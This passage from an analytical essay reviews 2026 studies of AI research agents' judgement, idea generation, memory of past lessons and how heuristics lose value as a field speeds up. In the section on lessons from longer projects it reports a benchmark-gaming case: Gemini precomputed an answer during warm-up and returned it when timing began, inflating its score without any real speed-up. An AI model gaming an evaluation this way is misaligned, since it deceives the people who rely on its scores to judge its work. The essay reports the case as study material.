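The human figure also doesn't represent typical pairs, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher saw a clear winner. On typical pairs, researchers' first opinions hardly agreed at all. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that there were enough resources for a considered opinion. The benchmark measures agreement with quick expert opinion, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to check those opinions.

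A simpler test of the general filter is whether a model can spot a badly designed study. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' soundness scores. According to *rTaste*, models judging soundness are strongly biased towards approval. A filter that passed 90% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones would raise the share of good ideas in the earlier example only from 5% to 5.6%.

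*rTaste* also tested how well agents choose among their own ideas. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, the agents forecast whether each would pass a threshold and ranked the five in each set. Other AI systems then tried to run all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and judged their value.

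Two models checked whether each experiment was new, and three auditing models then judged whether it was sound and valuable. 194 experiments met all three standards. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Agents' forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals. A single researcher could search the literature and read the code before forecasting, while the agent that forecast for a team had no tools and worked from other agents' drafts. Overall, this extra preparation made no measurable difference.

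To study how models choose a project's next direction, Trehan and Chopra paired the future work proposed in 19 machine-learning papers with plausible alternatives from similar papers, which gave 80 pairs. Eight models saw each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the paper's own direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. A model choosing at random would choose the paper's own direction both times in 25% of pairs.

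In 35 of the 169 cases where models consistently preferred the alternative, they chose scaling up or generalising the work over a new method or an application. They made the opposite choice less often. A general principle might explain this, since a model that has read a lot of advice to prefer methods that scale could apply it where the project needs something else. But 35 is only about a fifth of the cases, and Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of alternative was on offer.

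The authors' choice isn't necessarily right, either. In a small pilot, ten people given 23 of the pairs chose it 61% of the time, which suggests that knowledgeable people would often disagree with the authors too. They saw each pair in only one order, so their figure can't be compared directly with the models' figures.

### Generating ideas

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, from machine-learning systems to automated research. They then compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published from January to August 2026, using the similarity of those papers to one another as the human baseline.

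The agents' sources matched those of the 2026 papers about 26% as well as the papers' sources matched one another, and their ideas matched only 18% as well. In one area, when the agents worked on assigned topics and could see one another's proposals, they covered most of the tasks and methods that people were working on, but only about half of the combinations. They matched the research problems people chose far more often than the approaches people took, and hardly ever matched people's detailed plans.

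One 2026 paper addressed the time that some models waste fetching sub-networks from slower memory. It retrained the part of the model that chooses between sub-networks to reuse recent ones. One agent identified the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which sub-networks it would need, so that they could be fetched early. Another agent, built on the same underlying model as the first, proposed roughly what the paper did. Both approaches are reasonable, and choosing between them requires knowing how such models behave when retrained.

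The gap between problems and approaches is partly inevitable, because approaches are more specific. The 2026 papers matched one another on problems several times as often as on approaches. Relative to that human baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on plans than on problems, but Llama 4 Scout reached only about a third of the baseline on every measure. The finding that models are better at choosing what to study than how to study it may therefore apply to some models more than others.

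Matching human papers is also an imperfect measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received the lowest ratings in a blind review by 11 people. That review gives better evidence of a gap. On a 100-point scale, reviewers rated the AI proposals 20 points below the papers for chance of success, but only 4 points below for presentation. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst on chance of success, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. However, some of the 20-point gap may come from selection, because researchers usually publish ideas that worked, while nobody had tested the proposals.

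The agents in *rTaste* also tended to choose obvious experiments. About 44% of their experiments matched follow-ups that models had listed after reading only the paper. For one paper, all eight single agents and teams running on the four larger models wrote the same check first. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) similarly reports that language models' ideas cover a much smaller range of problems and contributions than human ideas.

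But reviewers judged that 73 of the 194 good experiments in *rTaste* went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of those 73.

Hall and Myers ran a similar comparison outside machine learning. They asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, giving them summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples. AI graders and PhD candidates compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question mattered more.

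On study design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 did better than Snyder. The recent models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to separate one possible cause from others. Looking for them is a general principle of comparison, like changing one thing at a time. Most of the models did not propose better questions.

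The result fits the idea that AI systems find general principles easier than knowledge of what matters in a field. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so the comparison of questions may not measure anything stable. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person chose it. The comparison of designs also has a weakness, because Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, when researchers had fewer methods. Hall was also Snyder's student and is a frequent coauthor of his, so he isn't a neutral judge.

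### What the pattern suggests

Models do best when they can test ideas against a clear score, or when a good design follows from the logic of comparison. They do worse at choosing between proposals, finding a worthwhile question and settling on a specific approach. This is roughly what we would expect if general principles supplied most of what is needed to judge results, a modest part of what is needed to choose between proposals, and little of what is needed to generate ideas. The 22% in the filter example is then a reasonable guess for choosing, but no experiment has measured it. TasteVal could support a larger role for principles, because general competence at running experiments was enough there to match experts on problems the models had never seen. However, most of the winning submissions used components from the published literature, so they also depended on knowledge of the field.

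At least four other explanations could produce some of the same pattern:

- *Measurement.* Models did worst where the correct answer is somebody's opinion. If experts agree with one another only slightly more often than chance, even a model with perfect judgement can't score much better.
- *Choice of models.* IdeaTaste tested mostly small or inexpensive models, while TasteVal included the strongest ones available. In *rTaste*, the four larger models proposed about three good experiments out of every five, and the two smaller ones only about one.
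- *Training.* Developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so models may be better at those tasks whether or not the skills involved are general. Developers are also starting to train models as judges of research, which could narrow the gap in choosing.
- *Feedback.* A published paper reflects months of experiments, while an agent in IdeaTaste wrote its proposal in at most 20 steps, without running anything. People might also struggle to name the right approach before trying a few.

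The benchmarks also don't show that the models' strengths come from applying the principles. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its runs and still did well, so a good score may depend more on knowing the literature and searching quickly than on careful method. Researchers could test this with a factorial experiment on tasks like those in TasteVal. They would give one copy of a model written principles of method, another a current summary of what works in the field, a third both and a fourth neither, with enough attempts in each condition to measure the interaction. Repeating the experiment with a two-year-old summary would show how much of the score depends on knowledge that goes out of date.

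## Passing lasting principles to an AI researcher and testing whether they transfer

A developer can write methodological principles into instructions that an AI researcher reads at the start of every project, have the agent keep notes from its own past projects, or train the principles into the model's weights. Each approach fails differently when a principle doesn't fit the problem.

### Instructions, notes and weights

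A person can write an instruction such as "give the baseline as many trials as the new method" in a minute, and can correct it just as quickly. AI systems can also write instructions. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness, the program and standing instructions around a model. Opus inspected how agents running on another model, LongCat-2.0, had worked on three software optimisation tasks, and revised the harness four times. It ended with three main rules: find out what the scoring program rewards, try one larger change when the score stops rising, and protect the best verified version from late mistakes.

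Li and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the average score by 0.12 on the three original tasks and by 0.06 on other optimisation tasks. With a different model, GPT-5.5, the gain on such tasks was 0.03. The harness produced no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. None of the rules is about a particular technique, so they look like meta-heuristics, but they didn't help everywhere. An agent can also follow a sound rule when the reason for it doesn't apply, as with the earlier rule against combining changes in an ablation.

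Agents write notes themselves, usually when a project ends. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote "insight cards", each recording a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, the recommended action and when it would fail. Adding or deleting a card takes almost no effort, so notes are the easiest store to keep current. But each note generalises from very few projects, and an agent may apply it to a new problem that only looks similar. If nobody reviews the notes, one wrong assumption can affect many later projects.

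Training a principle into a model's weights takes far more examples than stating it in words. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, using 128 chips for each of the larger models. Nobody had to put a principle into words, which helps when experts can't explain their own judgement. But nobody can read the resulting rule, and correcting it means training again.

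A model may also learn a shortcut. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. One version began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Picking the newer idea usually works on a benchmark whose records keep improving, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two equally new ideas.

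### Agents that keep their history

To find out whether experience with one problem helps with the next, Qin and colleagues arranged machine-learning tasks in nine families of three to five tasks each. In one family, all five tasks use the same table of 6,000 rows and 150 columns, but each has a different target to predict, which depends on a different handful of columns. Other families involve finding a formula that fits some data, forecasting electricity use or road traffic, and modelling ordinary business datasets. An agent had 30 minutes per task. It could submit several solutions but had to choose one as final without seeing scores on the hidden test data.

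Five agents worked through every family of tasks twice, once keeping their conversation, files, code and results from task to task, and once starting each task afresh. The comparison excludes the first task in each family, when no agent had any history, which leaves 32 tasks per agent.

Qin and colleagues measured the quality of the first valid solution, the quality of the final one, and how efficiently the agent searched. The search score is

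*U* = (1/*B*) ∫ *r*(*t*) d*t*,

where *B* is the time allowed and *r*(*t*) is the best hidden-test score among the solutions submitted by time *t*, or zero if there are none yet. Suppose an agent submits a solution worth 0.8 after 6 minutes and never improves on it. Its search score is 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. An agent that submits the same solution after 15 minutes gets 0.40. On a scale of 100 points, the first agent is 24 points ahead in search, although the two final solutions are identical.

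The table shows the average gain from keeping history, in points.

| Agent | Search | First solution | Final solution | Minutes to first valid solution, with and without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | 9.5 and 18.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 | 7.7 and 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 6.1 and 8.5 |
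| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 and 9.2 |

History sped up the search for all five agents, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. The agents without history mostly caught up. The average gap in best score was 24 points after a quarter of the time, 15.7 after half, and 1.2 at the deadline.

Most of the search gain came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues measured progress only from each run's first valid solution, Sonnet kept a 6.6-point advantage, but the other agents' gains fell to between −1.1 and +1.5 points. When the researchers also subtracted the quality of the first solution, no agent had an advantage. Principles of method should help most after the first valid solution, when the agent has to tell real improvements from lucky ones. The agents seem to have carried over mainly working code and a good starting point.

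Even Sonnet's final gain was uneven, at 41.2 points in the formula-finding family and 18.5 in energy forecasting, but only about 1.2 on average in the other seven families. Qin and colleagues suggest that more capable models have less to gain because they already do well from a fresh start.

The smaller search gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repeats, more than the average gain for either GPT model. Still, if history made no difference, all five gains would be positive only about once in 32 tries. In one family, GPT-5.6 Sol's search and final gains from history shrank as its time per task rose from 15 minutes to an hour.

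### Relevant and irrelevant notes

An agent that keeps its history has old code as well as lessons. To test the lessons separately from the code, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task in the energy family and let only insight cards pass between tasks. Some agents received matched cards from earlier tasks in the same family, some received the same number of shuffled cards from unrelated families, and some received none.

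| Agent | Final solution, matched against no cards | Final solution, matched against shuffled | First solution, matched against shuffled | Search, matched against shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 | −2.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 | +5.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 | +3.9 | −27.3 |
| Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.6 | −15.5 |

Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution, but the cards' relevance made little difference to the final one. Sonnet's final solutions improved by 14.7 points with matched cards and 14.9 with shuffled ones. GPT-5.4's improved by 5.0 and 4.8 points, respectively.

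This may be evidence that lasting principles transfer. Cards about a different problem can't supply the right settings, so any help they give must come from something more general, such as trying a simple seasonal forecast first. But reading any cards might have made the agents plan more carefully, or the runs without cards may have gone badly by chance, since there were only four tasks. Developers could check by giving some agents cards that contain only principles of method, and others cards of the same length with no useful advice.

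In one run on a solar power task, an agent had cards suggesting that it combine a repeating pattern with a correction for what the pattern misses. The data in an earlier task had repeated every 96 steps. The agent checked the new data, found the strongest repetition at about 288 steps, and used that number instead. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with shuffled cards. The cards had given the agent something to measure, which tends to stay useful longer than a stored value.

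### Old lessons applied too broadly

Sonnet used its cards less carefully in another energy task. One of its 21 matched cards appeared to describe the same dataset and listed one kind of model as the best known. Sonnet built that kind of model and had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With shuffled cards, it took 21.4 minutes but tried a wider range of models and reached an error of 0.543. With no cards, it reached 0.538. The matched card made Sonnet faster but its result worse, because Sonnet treated the close resemblance as proof that the old answer still held.

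Opus 5 drew a sensible lesson from a failure and then overused it. On its first task in one family, it launched a large set of test runs before saving any solution, and the deadline passed with nothing submitted. It then wrote itself a rule: "Write a valid final within the first ~3 minutes, before any tuning." On a later task, Opus quickly trained a model on a subset of the data and made only two valid submissions. The agent without history trained 11 neural networks, combined them and made eight valid submissions. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, Opus scored 0.978 and the agent without history scored 0.998. Other programs were sharing the computer, which may explain some of the gap.

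The rule left out the reason for the action it prescribed. Its purpose was to ensure that something was ready at the deadline. A quick first submission does that in three minutes, so this purpose doesn't require caution during the other 27. Qin and colleagues recommend that agents store each lesson with the conditions in which they learned it and the evidence that should make them revise it, much as a person would write "in situation S, do A, because C".

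Agents that kept their history also didn't learn to distrust a score they had been optimising. In one formula-finding task, Kimi K3 reused its earlier search tools and soon found a formula that explained 96% of the variation in its development data and 59% in the hidden data. It kept adding terms until the development figure reached 99.98%, then submitted that formula, which did worse on the hidden data than predicting the average. Such mistakes were large, but on average they were about as common with history as without it.

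### Lessons from longer projects

The tasks in Continual AutoResearch last half an hour, while those in *Beyond Final Scores* last 2 to 12 hours. Li and colleagues gave seven models 36 tasks, each with a working but deliberately poor program to improve. Scores run from 0 for the starting program to 1 for an expert's solution.

To test transfer, Li and colleagues picked one source task from each of four categories. Each model reviewed its own best attempt at the source task and wrote a short file of what had worked, what had failed and what might help elsewhere. Using the file, it then attempted other tasks from the same category, 19 in all, three times each. They compared the results with the model's three earlier attempts without the file.

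| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

DeepSeek had the lowest scores without lessons and gained the most from them. Its lessons emphasised checking the task's constraints, verifying results and going back to an earlier version when a change failed. Without the lessons, 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero, and with them none did. The lessons are principles of method, and they addressed DeepSeek's weakest point, losing good results it had already found.

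Lessons about particular techniques did worse. Opus 4.7 had learned to speed up a program by caching, which means storing answers for reuse. It spent six rounds applying this to a program that compares pairs of words, although nearly every pair was new, so there was almost nothing to reuse. Gemini learned a trick that raised its score without any real speed-up. In a task about speeding up a standard calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result when the timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, which adds about 0.033 to the average over 19 tasks. Without the trick, Gemini's average change in best score would have been about −0.03 instead of +0.003.

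The comparison may overstate how much the lessons help. Li and colleagues kept only target tasks on which every model's earlier attempts had left room to improve, then used those same attempts as the baseline. A task can pass this filter because the earlier attempts were unlucky, and new attempts would then tend to score higher even without lessons. This bias would be largest for erratic models such as DeepSeek. Using new attempts without lessons as the baseline would remove it.

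Models also did better with extracted lessons than with access to all the files from the source task, and better with their own lessons than with another model's. GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it used LongCat's lessons, and GLM's lessons didn't help LongCat. If the lessons contained only universal principles, it should matter little which model wrote them. It may matter because a model writes down the principles it tends to neglect, and different models neglect different ones.

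### Carrying over a procedure for making improvements

Another approach is to store principles as a program that improves other programs. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a task agent does a job and a meta agent rewrites the task agent's code and its own. The underlying language model stays the same, so anything the system learns has to be in its code and stored files. The system keeps an archive of past versions and builds new ones mostly from those that scored well.

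Zhang and colleagues first ran the system on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To isolate the skill of making improvements, they froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. They measured the gain in grading accuracy, which is scored from 0 to 1, and each figure is the median of five runs.

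| What came from the earlier jobs | Gain in accuracy after 50 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the system had learned something about making improvements that wasn't specific to paper review or robots. An older system, whose improvement procedure people had adapted by hand to the first two jobs, gained nothing on the third.

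Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features the meta agent added to its own code. One records the score of every version and compares recent averages with older ones. Another stores conclusions and plans, such as a note that one change to the paper reviewer had overcorrected, making it accept almost everything. Keeping records and making fair comparisons would help in almost any experimental work.

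The gain of 0.63 overstates how much the principles helped. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't grade, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank in a longer test, in which the meta agent could keep rewriting itself for 200 attempts. The transferred system reached 0.640 and a system starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with the agents that kept their history, the main benefit was speed, and a system starting from scratch apparently reached similar results given enough time.

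### Judging papers from later years

A principle that works on a new problem today may still fail in a few years, so researchers also need to test a system's judgement on work that appeared after the system learned it. Tong and colleagues did this with models they trained to judge scientific papers. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they made pairs from the same subfield and period. In each training pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and a lead of at least 30%. The model read both titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, chose one paper, and received a reward if it chose the more cited one.

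The main test has 1,000 such pairs that were not in the training data, and a later test has 904 pairs from 2025. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gain over the same model before training in percentage points.

| Judge built on | Main test | 2025 papers | Gain from training, main test | Gain from training, 2025 papers |
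|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 80.9 | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.5 | 73.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.9 | 72.5 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.8 | 65.9 | 44.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.9 | 66.3 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9 | 58.7 | 11.6 | 13.3 |

The two Qwen3 judges did no worse on the 2025 papers than on the main test, while four of the five Qwen2.5 judges lost about seven or eight points. A likely reason is that these versions of Qwen3 came out in the summer of 2025, whereas Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024 and can't have been trained on anything written later. To check that the Qwen3 judges weren't just relying on memorized papers, Tong and colleagues tested them on pairs published after the models' release, and they still scored 80.4% and 81.4%. But recent knowledge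 of the field can help a judge even on papers it hasn't seen, and that part of its skill would go out of date.

Tong and colleagues also trained judges on computer science papers alone. The Qwen3 versions improved in every other field. In physics, for example, the 4B judge rose from 51.8% to 60.6%, compared with 74.1% after training on all fields, so computer science papers alone produced about 40% of the full gain. The largest Qwen2.5 judge did as well overall after training on computer science alone as after training on everything (81.8% against 81.5%). The judges evidently learned something that applies across fields. Transfer was weaker in biology, which was almost absent from the training data. The two Qwen3 judges gained 3.1 and 5.6 points there, on a test of only 160 pairs.

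A second study is less encouraging. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a small neural network to predict a paper's citations over its first five years from its title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy was fairly stable for papers published up to 2019, then declined for those from 2020 to 2023. Li and Jacobson attribute the decline to the changing mix of papers, because computer science grew very quickly during those years. The decline came from physics and mathematics, while accuracy within computer science stayed about the same.

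Li and Jacobson trained a new network for each test year on papers from the eight years before it. MIRAI's decline therefore means that recent papers became harder to predict even with fresh training, not that a single model became outdated. Encouragingly, though, accuracy held up in computer science, where research was changing quickly.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured ageing more directly. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter language model on the web text of each year and tested every model on every year. They compared the error of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t* with that of a model trained on year *t* itself:

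Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

This excess error grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was also larger when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer, and an AI researcher's training text is always older than the research it is doing.

Predicting text is a harsher test than judging papers because a model's error rises when people write longer documents or discuss new subjects, even if their standards of good work haven't changed. Thomas and colleagues found that ability on particular tasks can rise or fall over the years. Two versions of GPT-5.6 became worse at predicting citations in scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news. Across 19 models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's gave an average error about a third lower than predicting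 it from the average of all earlier years. Anyone who relies on a trained judge should therefore retest it each year and give the latest result the most weight.

### How much one later year can show

A test on 2025 papers comes too soon to show that judgement lasts. In the earlier audit of advice, bets on particular techniques had a half-life of about 7.5 years, so if a judge had learned only such bets, about 9% of what it learned would be out of date after a year. For the Qwen3 30B judge, that is about 1.2 points of its 13-point gain. With test sets of about 1,000 and 900 pairs, chance can produce a difference of 3.4 points, so a judge that had learned only perishable knowledge could easily pass.

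The table also shows weak signs of ageing. The untrained Qwen3 models did better on the 2025 pairs than on the main test, so those pairs may have been easier for them, and the gain from training is a fairer comparison. That gain was 9% to 24% smaller on the 2025 papers for seven of the eight judges, all of them Qwen models. These aren't seven independent results, because the judges all answered the same questions. The two tests also differ in other ways. For example, the main test requires a lead of 32 citations in every field, while the 2025 test accepts 12 in mathematics and in the group of smaller fields. Still, the figures fit a half-life of several years as well as they fit permanence.

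Tests of this size could reliably detect a 7.5-year half-life only if the papers came from about five years after the training period. Instead of waiting, researchers could train a judge on papers up to 2015, leave it unchanged, and test it on papers from each year since then. The underlying language model would have been trained on later text, so they would also need a model trained only on old text, like those that Thomas and colleagues built.

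The labels also rest on short-term citations. Tong and colleagues counted them in July 2026, roughly 7 to 19 months after the 2025 papers came out. Early citations partly reflect what is fashionable, and a paper whose value emerges slowly would be labelled the loser. Li and Jacobson found that five-year citations were easier to predict than one-year citations, probably because early counts are noisier. Noisy labels lower any judge's score, so the 2025 scores could understate the judge's skill at predicting long-run citations. The scores also can't show whether it recognises work that will matter in ten years.

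### Principles or habits of citation

Even if the judges keep their accuracy for decades, they might have learned what people cite rather than what makes research good. For example, people in many fields have long tended to cite broadly useful tools more than narrow applications. A judge that relied on this habit would pass the tests on later years and unfamiliar fields without learning anything about sound method.

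In one example, the 30B judge correctly preferred a general optimisation algorithm to a method for generating training data, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. This reasonable argument could also help a researcher decide what to work on, but it is about the kind of paper and doesn't show whether the result is true. The judge is given only titles, abstracts and dates, which usually don't show how well anyone tuned the baseline or how many runs support the result.

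Tong and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations for their Qwen3 judges' gains. The judges still gained 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair came from the same academic or had closely matched topics. They also improved at predicting peer reviewers' scores, reaching 79.4% and 88.5% on submissions to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers read the whole paper, so this suggests the judges learned something about quality. However, the test was easy because it paired submissions from the top tenth with ones from the bottom tenth, typically 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale.

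Li and Jacobson's work suggests that citation prediction captures only part of quality. They had a language model write 32 research proposals at a time and used MIRAI, which predicts citations, to choose one. Another language model judged the chosen proposals more significant than unselected ones, by 0.82 points out of 10, and slightly clearer, but no more novel or technically sound. When a language model chose instead, its picks beat MIRAI's in 62% of comparisons and lost in 22%. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, and language models may share preferences.

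The same doubt applies to using such a judge to train another model. Tong and colleagues rewarded a 30B model for proposing ideas that their 4B judge preferred. Three other language models then preferred its ideas to those of the original 30B model 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a 4B model without citation training, the figure was 73.0%. If 50% means no improvement, about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on the judge's citation training.

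Using experimental results instead of citations as labels avoids the problem of popularity, but models trained on them can still transfer poorly. Mule and colleagues used results from public leaderboards in language processing, and their best model chose the better idea in 77.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On benchmarks from other fields, with results from 2024 onwards, the fully trained versions scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, but the drop is large. Because the subject and the period changed together, it is unclear which change caused more of the drop.

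Researchers could use the re-tests of transformer modifications by Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues to check whether a model has learned principles or habits. The model would read the original papers, without the re-tests, and predict which modifications would hold up. If it had learned to recognise sound method, rather than just to favour modifications that became popular, it should do better than a ranking by citations, particularly when it can see the full papers and how each team tuned its baseline. Researchers would need re-tests published after the model's training data ended, since it may have read the older ones.

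## What acceleration does to each kind of heuristic

If a trained judge loses about a tenth of its skill in a year, its developers can retrain it annually and hardly notice the decline. When AI speeds up the field, several years of change may happen in one, and the judge would then need retraining every few months.

### Taste as a stock

Sourbut treats research taste as a stock that grows with experience and loses value as research moves the frontier away from the cases the researcher learned from. Even a researcher's own discoveries reduce its value, because they lead into territory where old intuitions are less reliable. People's taste also declines through age or distraction. Between training runs, an AI system's weights stay the same, so its taste loses value only because the field changes.

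Suppose an AI researcher learns *L* valid lessons a year, the lessons have a half-life of *h* years at the field's old speed, and the field now moves *a* times as fast. The stock settles where gains equal losses:

*S* = *Lh* / (*a* ln 2).

With 20 new lessons a year and a half-life of two years, the researcher ends up with about 58 valid lessons. If lessons expire ten times as fast, it ends up with about 6, unless it also learns faster.

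Sourbut leaves open how far taste generalises within a field, and points out that this is the same question as how fast taste loses value. If a heuristic works far from the cases it was learned from, it loses little value when the frontier shifts moderately. Sourbut also expects the loss of value to limit what an AI system can gain from absorbing every textbook and expert interview once, but doesn't know by how much.

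### Counting change instead of years

When a field speeds up, the half-life of a set of tips gets shorter in years, so it is safer to measure it in units of change, such as one year of progress at the old speed. A half-life of two such units stays the same at any speed.

Counting this way requires a measure of the field's progress to use in place of calendar time. One candidate is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which falls as algorithms and data improve. The three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months. A two-year half-life for tips would then equal three or four halvings. If the halvings later came every two months, the same tips would have a half-life of six to eight months.

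This clock is an imprecise guide to how long heuristics last. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and a tenfold fall would mean a halving every 3.6 months. Some of that fall comes from better choices of training text, which don't affect most advice about optimizers. Heuristics also go out of date at different rates. "Use multiples of 64" needs rechecking with each generation of chips, and new chips take years to reach data centres however quickly agents edit training scripts.

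### A model with two layers

Suppose a share *w* of an AI researcher's taste is durable and the rest consists of bets that expire at a constant rate per unit of change. If the researcher last updated its knowledge *t* years ago, the remaining value is

value = *w* + (1 − *w*) × 2^(−*at*/*h*).

This assumes that the layers add, so the principles keep their full value even when every bet has expired. The layers might multiply instead, making the principles worthless alone, because a researcher who can run a perfect comparison but knows nothing about current models may have nothing worth comparing. The durable layer then stays at 1, the current layer shrinks to 2^(−*at*/*h*), and the total value is their product, which doesn't depend on *w*.

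The table uses a half-life of two years and an update six months ago.

| Speed of the field (*a*) | Added, *w* = 0.3 | Added, *w* = 0.7 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

At the old speed, raising the durable share from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the value by 0.06. At ten times the speed, it increases the value by 0.33 if the layers add, but not at all if they multiply.

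Two years is a guess, and it is pessimistic compared with the 7.5 years from the audit of Bengio's list. With 7.5 years, the bottom row would be 0.74, 0.89 and 0.63. But Bengio's list was meant for beginners, and the newest settings at a leading laboratory probably go out of date sooner than textbook defaults.

### Whether the layers add or multiply

At the old speed, the two forms give such similar values that researchers can't tell them apart from ordinary experience. The values differ noticeably only when most of what a researcher knows has gone out of date, and few experiments have created that situation.

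AM came close in number theory. Its rules about sets were still true there, but its progress slowed sharply, roughly as the product form predicts. In the invented example of 200 ideas, the general filter also achieved much less once the field-specific filter stopped working.

Judging results fits the additive form better, because a sound test separates real gains from luck whether or not the researcher understands the method. EURISKO's general heuristics also stayed useful after the war game's organisers changed the rules. But EURISKO could simulate new battles, so it was also rebuilding its specific knowledge.

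Experiments with language models provide little evidence on whether principles work on their own, because the models' weights already contain so much knowledge. In Continual AutoResearch, Sonnet 4.6 gained as much from unrelated notes as from relevant ones. This might show that principles work on their own, but the model's weights already contained a great deal about forecasting.

Researchers could test whether the layers of principles and field knowledge add or multiply by giving models written principles together with either a current or an outdated summary of the field. Suppose principles raise a model's score from 50 to 60 when its summary is current. If the layers add, principles should also raise the score by 10 points when the summary has lost half its value. If the layers multiply, principles should raise it by 5. I would guess that the answer depends on the task, with the layers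 closer to multiplying when a model chooses ideas and closer to adding when it judges results.

### OpenAI's loss record

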